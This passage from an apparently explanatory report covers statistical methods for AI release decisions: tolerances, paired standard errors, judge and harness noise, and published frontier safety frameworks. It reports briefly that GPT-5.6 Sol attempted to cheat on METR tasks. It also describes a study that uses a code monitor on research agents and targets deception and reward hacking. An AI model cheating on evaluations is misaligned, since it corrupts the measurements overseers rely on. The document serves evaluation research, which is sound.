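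The method suits only some rows of the table. The FDA's guidance covers whether a drug works and expressly excludes its safety, though a draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does cover comparisons of risk. Instruction-following fits the method because the aim is to keep a benefit that users already have. Over-refusal is a harm, and here there is no earlier improvement to take a share of, so its tolerance has to be based on how much users can bear.

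The FDA allows two kinds of leeway that developers will be tempted to copy. It accepts that a larger M2 may be justified when the new drug has an important advantage, such as better safety. By the same reasoning, a company might accept a bigger loss of instruction-following for much better resistance to jailbreaks, as long as the approvers say so before the tests. The FDA may also be flexible when a trial narrowly fails to rule out a loss of M2 but clearly rules out a loss of M1. A developer that wants this leeway should write down who may use it and how narrow a miss qualifies.

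### The tolerances in the example

| Metric | Items | Tolerance | Equivalent in items | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 500 | 3 points | 15 | keep half of a 6-point gain |
| Coding | 1,000 | 2 points | 20 | just above a 1.5-point difference between repeated runs |
| Over-refusal | 2,000 | 1 point | 20 | at most 10,000 extra refusals per million harmless requests |

The noise floor alone doesn't make a loss acceptable, so the coding tolerance needs a second justification. The company decided that its users could accept one extra failure in every 50 coding tasks. Otherwise, it would have had to build a larger test to detect smaller losses.

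The over-refusal tolerance is more generous than it looks, because the incumbent wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and an extra point would double that rate. Approvers who would object to a doubling should choose a smaller number now. All three measured losses are smaller than their tolerances, but the candidate could still fail because the true losses may be larger than the measured ones.

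Efficacy rows also need a pass mark, set as a minimum gain. Every release carries some risk of harms that nobody measured, and the company has no reason to take that risk for a candidate that brings no real improvement.

### Which rows should block

A row should be able to block a release if it measures a harm that no gain elsewhere could make up for, such as serious help with a weapon, or a loss that the company has promised users it will not allow. In the example, instruction-following is the only one of the three side-effect rows that can block a release, because the company sold the previous release on its improved instruction-following and customers built products around it. If coding or over-refusal fails, the approvers may still release the candidate, but they must record their reasons.

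In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) used a simulation of robots that receive new versions of their skills to measure how blocking some versions affects task success. Each new version had to pass four separate checks: whether the rest of the system could still use it, whether the existing safety policies still constrained it, whether its behaviour had drifted, and whether the robot could still recover from failure. Over six rounds of upgrades, robots using these checks completed 67.4% of their tasks and never activated an unsafe version. Robots that took every upgrade completed 72.9%, but their rate of unsafe activations had reached 60% by the last round. The checks therefore lowered task success by 5.5 points. Language models may well behave differently, though a similar trade-off is likely.

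If too many rows can block a release, good candidates will fail by chance. A harmless candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent rows has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. The company can raise those odds with larger tests, or it can reserve blocking for the rows that warrant it.

Schultzberg reports in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* that side-effect metrics, which the software company Spotify calls guardrail metrics, already trigger rollbacks in 42% of its experiments. The article also advertises Spotify's testing software, so the figure may make the method look better than it is.

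### What published frameworks fix in advance

AI companies publish some of their release conditions, but these mostly concern models that have become too capable at something dangerous. A release table is mainly about abilities that have declined.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework describes its danger levels in words. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. For each automated test of such an ability, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the level. It also chooses an effectiveness measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. The conclusion still rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear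 how much assurance about the safeguards would be enough.

The framework was least complete for the most dangerous models. For models at the Critical level, OpenAI had committed to halting development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the framework provided. Two weeks later, it rated Astra Critical in an announcement that still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

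The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets the form of the pass marks but lets companies choose the marks themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI systems, quotes the relevant measure. Companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

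OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes the company's public summary under the code, adds "appropriate safety margins" to its tiers but doesn't say how large they are. It does explain that OpenAI has applied them by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule that out. Doubt counted against the release, as it does under a non-inferiority rule.

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are the minimum abilities at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, according to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quotes. The first level for weapons covers help that would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale", so someone still has to judge what counts as severe. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. METR found that xAI and Magic relied more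 heavily on benchmark numbers than most.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to set out in advance the safeguards that each dangerous level of capability would require. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and version 3.0 is built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports (Anthropic, 2026, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*). The company now relies somewhat less on conditions fixed beforehand and more on plans and assessments that it writes as it goes.

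None of this gives a developer a number for acceptable capability loss. METR listed nine elements that recur across twelve companies' policies, including capability thresholds, security and conditions for halting, but not a limit on capability loss. OpenAI's two documents contain no such limit either. A company that wants one for coding or instruction-following has to set its own.

### How small losses add up

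Losses within a 2-point tolerance on coding can add up, because each release becomes the incumbent against which the next is compared. Five releases that each lose 2 points would lower the score from 62% to 52%, although every release was within its tolerance. Instruction-following could lose its whole 6-point gain in just two releases that each lose 3 points. Drug statisticians call this drift biocreep. It can happen when a slightly worse drug becomes the standard against which companies test the next one.

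With a 5% error budget, a candidate just beyond a tolerance has up to a 5% chance of passing. If five such candidates come up for release in turn, the chance that at least one passes can reach 23%.

Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference model, as well as with the incumbent, limits the total loss across releases. Suppose a company keeps the model that scored 62% on coding as its reference and allows a total loss of 4 points. The first two releases pass, at 60% and 58%, and the next one fails at 56%. Each candidate is compared directly with the reference, so the sampling error does not grow with the number of releases in between. The company has to keep the old model in working order and update the reference as models improve. If later releases raise the coding score to 80%, a minimum of 58% protects very little, so the reference should move up to the best model released so far.

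A cumulative budget instead limits the total loss across releases. The company might allow coding scores to fall by a total of 4 points a year, and each release's loss counts against that total. This helps with planning, because a team that wants to make the model cheaper to run can see how much of the budget a safety change has already used.

The weakness of a budget is that it adds up uncertain measurements. If the company tests every release on fresh items, the standard error of the total after five releases is √5, or about 2.2, times that of a single comparison. A budget that counts losses and ignores gains will also run out even when nothing gets worse. If each comparison has a standard error of 1 point and the models' true performance stays the same, this budget will record an average loss of 0.4 points per release by chance, or 2 points over five releases.

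Crediting the gains solves that. If the company also keeps the same items and stored answers throughout, the scores in the middle cancel out. With S₀ for the starting score and S₁ and S₂ for the next two releases,

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) = S₂ − S₀

which is simply the comparison with a fixed reference. It therefore makes sense to let the fixed reference decide whether a release passes and to use the budget for planning. Reusing the same items for years has a cost of its own, because developers gradually learn what is in them, so the company should sometimes rerun both the reference and the candidate on new ones.

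### The case against fixed marks

No statistical rule makes half the right share of a gain to keep. If the approvers had chosen two-thirds, the tolerance on instruction-following would be 2 points, and the measured loss of 2.4 would already exceed it. The drug industry raised this objection when the FDA published draft guidance in 2010. EFSPI, a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, called the choice of M2 "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood" and wanted M1 to be enough. The final version kept the draft's definition of M2, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*. The FDA describes M2 as a matter of clinical judgement.

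Approvers who set no tolerance in advance still have to accept or refuse a particular loss when they decide on the release, and by then they know which answer lets it go ahead. Schultzberg argues that the main benefit of setting a margin is the discussion it forces, because a team has to state how much of one thing it would give up for another. He concedes that this is difficult the first few times. Most teams at Spotify start with the easier rule of stopping a change only when the data show harm, and almost all switch to setting margins within a year.

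A more serious objection is that companies rewrite their pass marks when keeping them would put them at a competitive disadvantage. In December 2025, METR counted Anthropic among eight developers whose policies set conditions for halting development. Two months later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, which is when a pause would most harm its competitive position.

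OpenAI wrote an exception into its rules in advance. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

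Written marks cannot bind people who have the authority to change them, but they can expose the change. Outsiders could see what Anthropic had given up because its earlier promise was public, whereas a standard that existed only in managers' heads could have disappeared without anyone noticing. Internal tolerances are usually not public, so a company should keep a dated copy with someone outside the team that wants the release. It can also rule that a new tolerance applies only to the next candidate. The approvers could then still decide that 3 points was too strict for instruction-following, but they could not use that decision to pass the model whose results prompted it.

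## Measuring each difference and showing its uncertainty

Once the approvers have written down the tolerances, the company can run both models on the test items. In the example, the incumbent follows 420 of 500 instructions and the candidate follows 408, which is 2.4 percentage points lower. The table also has to show how far the true gap could plausibly be from this measured one.

### Counting the answers that changed

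Most of the 500 items say nothing about which model is better, because both models passed them or both failed. The difference comes entirely from the rest. Let b be the number of items the candidate broke, meaning that the incumbent passed and the candidate failed. Let c be the number it fixed, and n the total. Give each broken item the value −1, each fixed item +1 and every other item 0. The average of these values is the paired difference:

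difference = (c − b) / n

Squaring −1 or +1 gives 1, so the average of the squared values is (b + c)/n. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

variance = (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n²

Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, which simplifies to

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

On instruction-following, the candidate broke 35 items and fixed 23. The standard error is √(58 − 144/500) / 500, or 1.52 points, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 0.6.

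Someone who knew only the two scores would have to treat them as coming from separate tests:

√(0.84 × 0.16/500 + 0.816 × 0.184/500) = 2.39 points

Pairing reduces the uncertainty because an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so its difficulty cancels out when we subtract one model's score from the other's. Without pairing, the company would need about 2.5 times as many instructions to reach the same precision. On coding, where the two models agree on 945 of 1,000 problems, it would need more than eight times as many problems.

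| Metric | Items | Got worse | Got better | Difference (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success, development | 400 | 6 | 54 | −12.0 | 1.84 | −15.61 to −8.39 |
| Jailbreak success, held-out | 200 | 8 | 22 | −7.0 | 2.69 | −12.28 to −1.72 |
| Instruction-following | 500 | 35 | 23 | −2.4 | 1.52 | −5.38 to +0.58 |
| Coding | 1,000 | 30 | 25 | −0.5 | 0.74 | −1.95 to +0.95 |
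| Over-refusal | 2,000 | 17 | 7 | +0.5 | 0.24 | +0.02 to +0.98 |

In the jailbreak rows, "got better" counts attacks that the candidate stops, and "got worse" counts attacks that succeed only against the candidate. Swapping b and c in the formula does not change the standard error.

These intervals account only for chance variation in which items were in the test. For example, the engineers chose the version that did best on the development prompts, and the interval of −15.61 to −8.39 does not correct for that selection.

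### Items that belong together

Paired differences are standard in other sciences, but AI developers were slow to use them. Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the industry usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead was real. He recommended reporting a standard error with every score, adjusting it for related questions, collecting several answers per question, analysing paired differences, and working out beforehand how many questions a test needs. In his invented example, "Dreadnought" beats "Galleon" on two of three tests, but the confidence interval on the difference excludes zero only for the mathematics test, which Galleon won.

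The formula with b and c assumes that the items are independent. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or setting one problem in several languages. Miller's correction starts from the same −1, 0 and +1 values. Subtract the average difference from each, add up the results within each group of related items, and square each group's total. Then

standard error = √(sum of squared group totals) / n

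The correction can be large. Miller compared the corrected and uncorrected standard errors of single scores on real tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

Suppose the 1,000 coding items in the example were 200 problems, each set in five programming languages, and that each problem's result always changed the same way in all five. The 30 broken and 25 fixed items would then be 6 broken and 5 fixed problems. The standard error would rise from 0.74 points to 1.66, and the interval would widen to between −3.7 and +2.7.

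Another way to handle groups is to draw whole questions at random from the test, with replacement, many times, and see how much the difference varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this because it tests the model on several paraphrases of each question. Either method needs a record of which items belong together, which the developer should make when building the test.

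### Answers that vary from run to run

A model that picks its words partly at random can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. The counts b and c already include this randomness, so the standard error accounts for it. But we cannot tell from them how many of the 58 changes on instruction-following would disappear if both models answered again.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. A developer can reduce prediction noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results, but can reduce data noise only by adding questions.

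Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show how much pairing and averaging can help. For two typical models that solve about half the problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. Either pairing the results or averaging several answers per problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging alone helps little because differences in difficulty between problems still cause most of the noise in the comparison.

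After averaging, an item can have a value such as −0.4, so the formula with b and c no longer applies. The general formula for the standard error is the standard deviation of the item values divided by √n.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature, which controls how freely it varies its wording, to zero. The test would then measure a setting that users may never get, and the change can make the estimate less precise. In one of his worked examples, the variance that repetition cannot remove triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, because the model now always passes questions it used to get right 60% of the time and always fails those it used to get right 40% of the time.

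Some published error bars count only how much a model's score varies when it is rerun on the same items. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives OpenAI's system cards as an example and notes that OpenAI warns that its intervals may be too narrow. Release decisions concern requests that users have not yet made, so the interval has to include data noise as well. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, provides statistical models for separating these sources of variation.

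Training also adds randomness. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, would produce a slightly different candidate. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than would be expected by chance, while on another test fewer did.

The approvers can usually ignore this because they are deciding about one finished set of weights. It matters if someone wants to blame the loss on the training method, or plans to retrain the model and expects the same result. Testing a single candidate cannot support either conclusion, no matter how many items the test contains.

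When a table has no item-level results, readers can estimate the standard error of a paired difference by using the standard error of one model's score, calculated from the score and the number of items. Wang found that the two are about the same on many tests. For instruction-following, this estimate is 1.64 points, close to the true 1.52. For coding, it is 1.53 points, twice the true figure, because the incumbent and the candidate are much more alike than the models Wang usually compared.

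The methods also extend to choosing among several candidates. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores at once and reproduces Miller's paired and grouped results when there are only two language models. Mandujano Reyes tried it on six open models and 1,497 questions. Developers can use a free software library, *evalci* (2026), for the calculations. It is not presented as offering new statistics, but it works directly with paired and grouped results.

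### When few answers change

Most of these intervals use the normal distribution, which describes averages well only when there is enough data. To test how much is enough, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3 to 100 items each, from models whose true ability they knew. At 100 items, the usual 95% interval for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower on smaller tests, and comparing two models on the same questions did not fix the problem.

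A model that passes all 20 items on a test gets a standard error of zero, so the usual interval has no width and the score looks certain. The paired formula fails in the same way when no answer changes. If two models get identical results on 200 items, b, c and the standard error are all zero, yet the models could still differ on up to about 1.5% of such requests.

A paired comparison can therefore have too little data even on a large test. The over-refusal row has 2,000 items, but only 24 results changed. Its interval, +0.02 to +0.98, just excludes zero, while an exact calculation gives weaker evidence of a rise. If each of the 24 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 7 would still occur 6.4% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence that over-refusal has risen at all is borderline.

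Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad assumption about the models' abilities and update it with the results. For single scores, the Wilson interval does about as well and is easy to calculate. Calculating either interval takes negligible time compared with running the tests, so a developer has little reason to avoid them for rows with few changes.

### When a model marks the answers

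Another model often decides whether an answer is harmful or follows an instruction. If this judge makes mistakes at random, it blurs the difference between the two models. Suppose it gets 10% of its decisions wrong in each direction. A model with a true score p then appears to score

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

and every difference shrinks to 80% of its real size. A true loss of 3.0 points would show up as 2.4.

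Adding more items does not fix this, nor does it remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge. Messing measured the effect of that choice by having three judges score 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety test. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall score. Their disagreements about particular answers and their sensitivity to the wording of the judging instructions brought the judges' share to 73%. In this test and another on political content, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were roughly two to three times as large.

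Messing then showed that a bigger sample can make an interval less trustworthy. He used people's votes and model judgements on pairs of chatbot answers from the website Chatbot Arena. With one judge and one set of instructions, 95% intervals worked reasonably well for 100 comparisons. At 2,000 comparisons, they contained the correct value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around that one judge's opinion.

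Messing's figures don't justify doubling or tripling the 1.52 points in the example. They are mostly for single scores, and a judge's strictness largely cancels out of a paired difference if it is the same for both models. A judge that treats the models differently is a bigger problem. If safety training makes the candidate's answers longer and the judge prefers short ones, the table will show a loss that isn't there. Messing's method does not yet measure this interaction between model and judge.

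The developer can check the judge's results by using more than one judge. In Messing's safety test, using three judges with three sets of instructions cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. Running every combination he tried, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only another 5%. The developer can also have people mark the items whose results changed, of which there are only 58 on instruction-following, without telling them which model gave which answer. They should also mark a sample of the unchanged items, in case the judge missed a change.

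### Test conditions can matter more than sampling

The software around a model during a test is called a harness. It formats and sends the items, supplies any tools and manages what the model can remember. Messing cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed the same model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. The standard error of a pass rate on 100 independent items is at most 5 percentage points, so readers could not have anticipated a gap that size from an ordinary error bar.

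For a release table, both models have to run on the harness that users will get. If the candidate comes with a new harness, the developer should also run the incumbent on it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a gain came from the new weights or the new harness.

Harnesses also affect models unequally. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using results from 17 models on six harnesses. Changing the harness typically moved a model's score by about 3.5 points relative to the other models. In the leaderboard's published results, the intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once he included the variation between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

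The scoring rule can matter just as much. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model attempted to cheat on some tasks, so the estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
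| as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the interval for the standard method is 40 hours, well below the estimates under the other two rules. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about which rule to use. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

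Routine details of scoring can dominate a result. Messing tested models on the multiple-choice test MMLU with four wordings of the instructions, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording did not ask for a single letter, so many answers ran on and were cut off. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share of the uncertainty due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. He excluded that wording because it no longer tested the same thing, which seems right. But a developer could easily have mistaken the result for a loss of knowledge.

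When reasonable people could score a row in two ways, the table should give the difference under both. Cheating should have its own row, because a single success rate can't show that a candidate cheats more often than the incumbent.

### Five ways to show one row

The instruction-following result can appear in a table in several forms.

| Display | Instruction-following |
|---|---|
| Bare scores | 84.0% and 81.6% |
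| An interval on each score | 84.0% (80.8 to 87.2) and 81.6% (78.2 to 85.0) |
| An interval on the difference | −2.4 points (−5.4 to +0.6) |
| Counts of changed items | 35 broken, 23 fixed |
| The same counts for a rerun of the incumbent | for instance, 21 broken, 19 fixed |

Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether a difference of 2.4 points is large. Adding an interval to each score can mislead them, because people tend to assume that overlapping intervals mean no real difference. In the held-out jailbreak row, the incumbent's interval (16.3% to 27.7%) overlaps the candidate's (10.1% to 19.9%), but the interval on the difference, −12.3 to −1.7 points, excludes zero. Miller's suggested table therefore gives the difference, its standard error and its interval, along with how closely the two models' results correlate.

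The counts show how many items broke and how many were fixed, which is hard to see from the interval. A net loss of 12 items could come from 12 broken and none fixed, or from 112 broken and 100 fixed. The average user sees the same small loss in both cases, but in the second, a company whose software relies on particular answers may find that much of it has stopped working. A reviewer can also use the counts to decide where to look, since one person can read 35 broken answers in an afternoon.

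Rerunning the unchanged model shows readers how much results vary by chance, without any statistics. The rerun figures in the table are only an illustration. If they were real, they would suggest that much of the churn between the incumbent and the candidate was due to chance, although the rerun lost only 2 items overall and the candidate lost 12. Subtracting the rerun's loss from the candidate's would be a mistake, because a single rerun is itself noisy. A rerun can also expose a fault in the harness or the marking, such as when the same weights appear to lose 5 points against themselves.

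The interval on the difference and the two counts are worth including in every row of a release table. The developer can put the rerun in a separate column or, if the table is crowded, directly beneath it.

### A table worth copying

Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, studied a change that many companies would make without a safety review. Mixture-of-experts models pass each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and running fewer of them saves time. The researchers kept about two-thirds of the experts that each model normally uses and sent it 472 harmful requests. In one version of the test, a jailbreak told the model not to refuse. These are some of the results for that version, with changes in percentage points:

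| Model | Harmful answers before | Change, main judge | Change, second judge | Rerun of the unchanged model: became harmful / became safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | +18.4 | +16.5 | 9 / 11 |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | +9.5 | +8.3 | 9 / 12 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | +6.6 | +5.3 | 17 / 19 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 41.7% | +0.8 | −4.7 | 14 / 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.6% | −0.6 | 0.0 | 12 / 4 |

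The last column helps readers interpret the differences in the table. GPT-OSS-20B gave 3 fewer harmful answers with fewer experts, but rerunning the original model changed its total by 8, so the −0.6 is not evidence of a real change. Qwen1.5-MoE gave 87 more harmful answers with fewer experts, while rerunning the original gave 2 fewer. The reruns differed even though the researchers had turned off random word choice, because processors do not repeat their arithmetic exactly when requests arrive in a different order. Across 84 such comparisons, the net change never exceeded 2.75 points.

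The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. For Ling-lite, one judge found slightly more harmful answers and the other found clearly fewer. Two people who did not know which version had produced each answer marked 587 answers from Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For Qwen1.5-MoE, they found a rise of 13.6 points when counting only clearly harmful answers and 17.0 when including partly harmful ones, which is close to the main judge's 18.4. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same two counts rose by 2.5 points, which could be chance, and 4.7 points, which probably is not.

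Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues chart the intervals with a shaded band of 3 points either side of zero, so that readers can compare each interval with a fixed margin. They disclose that they chose the margin after the first two models had run. Their main table omits the intervals and the number of answers that changed, and a release table should include both. They report that 101 answers became harmful for Qwen1.5-MoE, so 14 must have become safe. The paired formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval of roughly 14 to 23 points.

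Approvers who looked only at ability would have missed all this, because accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points in any model with accuracy results.

### Doubts that numbers cannot express

Some sources of uncertainty don't show up in an interval, such as a test that covers only English or a judge that nobody has checked. European medicines assessors have to describe similar gaps in their evidence, but in 2025 they still had no detailed guidance for doing so. *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment* (2025) collected 263 uncertainties from the public assessments of 64 cancer drugs. Assessors had described some as flaws in the evidence, some as the consequences of such flaws, and some only as a need for more data. A reader told only that "overall survival is uncertain" doesn't know why, by how much, or what anyone plans to do about it.

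The researchers, several of them from medicines agencies, sorted the entries until they could describe every one with the same four parts. The cause is the fact behind the doubt, such as a small trial. The aspect is what the doubt is about, such as the drug's effect in older patients. The type is the problem with the information, which may be scarce, unreliable, conflicting or of uncertain meaning. The strategy is the plan, either to reduce the doubt with further work or to accept it and add something like a warning.

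For the over-refusal row, a note with all four parts might be: "Only 24 results changed, which is too few to tell how much over-refusal has risen. We will test another 4,000 harmless requests before release." Ling-lite's row would need a different note, because its two judges disagree and testing more requests would not show which is right. Assessors rarely stated the type of doubt explicitly, although it determines which remedy can work.

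There is little evidence for this scheme. All 64 drugs had won approval, so the sample contains no doubts serious enough to prevent it, and only two experienced assessors gave feedback on the result. Nobody has tested whether the scheme improves decisions. Still, a developer has to write only a couple of sentences per row, and the strategy part requires someone to say what will happen next.

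## Testing whether a loss is within tolerance

The candidate's measured loss on instruction-following is 2.4 points, which is within the tolerance of 3, but its true loss may be greater than 3. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules for turning a measured difference into a decision, and they lead to different decisions on this row. The approvers therefore have to choose a rule before the tests run, as they do with the tolerance.

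### Three rules

Write the difference d so that a loss is negative. Let t be the tolerance and SE the standard error of the paired difference. The candidate passes if:

- **Point estimate:** d ≥ −t
- **No detected harm:** d + 1.645 × SE ≥ −t
- **Non-inferiority:** d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −t

The point-estimate rule compares the measured loss with the tolerance and ignores uncertainty in the measurement. The no-detected-harm rule stops the candidate only if the loss exceeds the tolerance even at the favourable end of the interval. The non-inferiority rule requires evidence that the loss is within the tolerance even at the unfavourable end.

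| Row | Difference | One-sided 95% bounds | Tolerance | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | −2.4 | −4.9 and +0.1 | 3 | pass | pass | fail |
| Coding | −0.5 | −1.7 and +0.7 | 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| Over-refusal (sign reversed) | −0.5 | −0.9 and −0.1 | 1 | pass | pass | pass |

Over-refusal passes narrowly, but the result needs a second check because it rests on only 24 changed results. A score test, which recalculates the standard error for each possible loss, moves the unfavourable bound from 0.90 to about 0.95 points, still within the tolerance of 1.

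Instruction-following fails the non-inferiority rule because the data are compatible with a loss of 4.9 points, although they are also compatible with no loss. If the true loss were 3 points, a test of this size would still show a loss of 2.4 points or less about 35% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the loss is acceptable.

Failing the non-inferiority rule doesn't show that the candidate is harmful, and the verdict column should make this clear. A row is "within tolerance" if it passes the non-inferiority rule, "beyond tolerance" if it fails the no-detected-harm rule, and "unsettled" otherwise. Instruction-following is unsettled, and because it is a blocking row, a company that uses the non-inferiority rule cannot release the candidate on this evidence.

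### What each rule lets through

The rules differ most in how they treat candidates that really are worse. These are the chances of passing the 500-item instruction-following test for different true losses, assuming that the standard error stays at 1.52 points:

| True loss (points) | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 | 91% | 99.8% | 37% |
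| 3 | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 9% | 63% | 0.2% |

A candidate that loses 5 points, well beyond the tolerance, would pass the no-detected-harm rule more often than not. The non-inferiority rule almost never passes such a candidate, but it also rejects 37% of candidates that have lost nothing.

The no-detected-harm rule also gives a team that wants its candidate released a reason to run a small test. With 50 items instead of 500, the standard error would be about 4.8 points, and the rule would pass any measured loss up to 10.9 points. The non-inferiority rule would require a measured gain of at least 4.9 points on the same small test, which gives the team a reason to run a larger one.

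Zhang and colleagues simulated a release with several slices of 512 items each. One slice had a true loss of 2.2 points, which exceeded the 2-point tolerance, while every other slice improved by 8 points. They ran the simulation 20,000 times and counted how often each rule released the candidate.

| Slices | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 92.7% | 2.9% |
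| 8 | 40.6% | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| 32 | 40.9% | 99.7% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse as slices are added because analysts usually demand stronger evidence of harm from each one. They do this because, with 32 slices, some will look harmful by chance. The simulation split the 5% chance of a false alarm among the slices, which left each with about 0.16%. This reduced false alarms, but it also meant the rule detected fewer real losses.

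The 99.7% is less alarming than it sounds, because the bad slice exceeded the tolerance by only 0.2 points, a difference users would barely notice. Another calculation in the same paper is more worrying. With a true loss of 20 points, a tolerance of 5 and a standard error of 10, the no-detected-harm rule releases the candidate 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

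Under the non-inferiority rule, a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing, but the share of passing candidates that are bad can be much higher. Suppose 100 candidates are given the instruction-following test, and 10 have lost nothing while 90 have lost just over 3 points. About 6 of the 10 pass, along with 4 or 5 of the 90, so roughly 40% of the candidates that pass are beyond the tolerance. Approvers should trust a pass less when the candidate comes from a training method that usually does damage.

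### A check that let 12-point drops pass

The no-detected-harm rule is easy to adopt without noticing, because a check that rejects proven harm looks strict. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a form of it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, their August 2026 study for the Anthropic Fellows Program.

The study tested whether AI agents could carry out safety-training research. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, the researchers chose an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each method, an agent wrote a description before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent it to a separate evaluator. A monitoring model checked the code first,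 to stop agents from using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agents shared a leaderboard and proposed 1,601 methods in total.

The evaluator measured the share of the gap that each method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, and used the geometric mean of those shares as the method's score. The table shows the best method's result for each failure, alongside the change in instruction-following.

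| Alignment failure | Model | Gap closed | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | fell |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | fell |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points |
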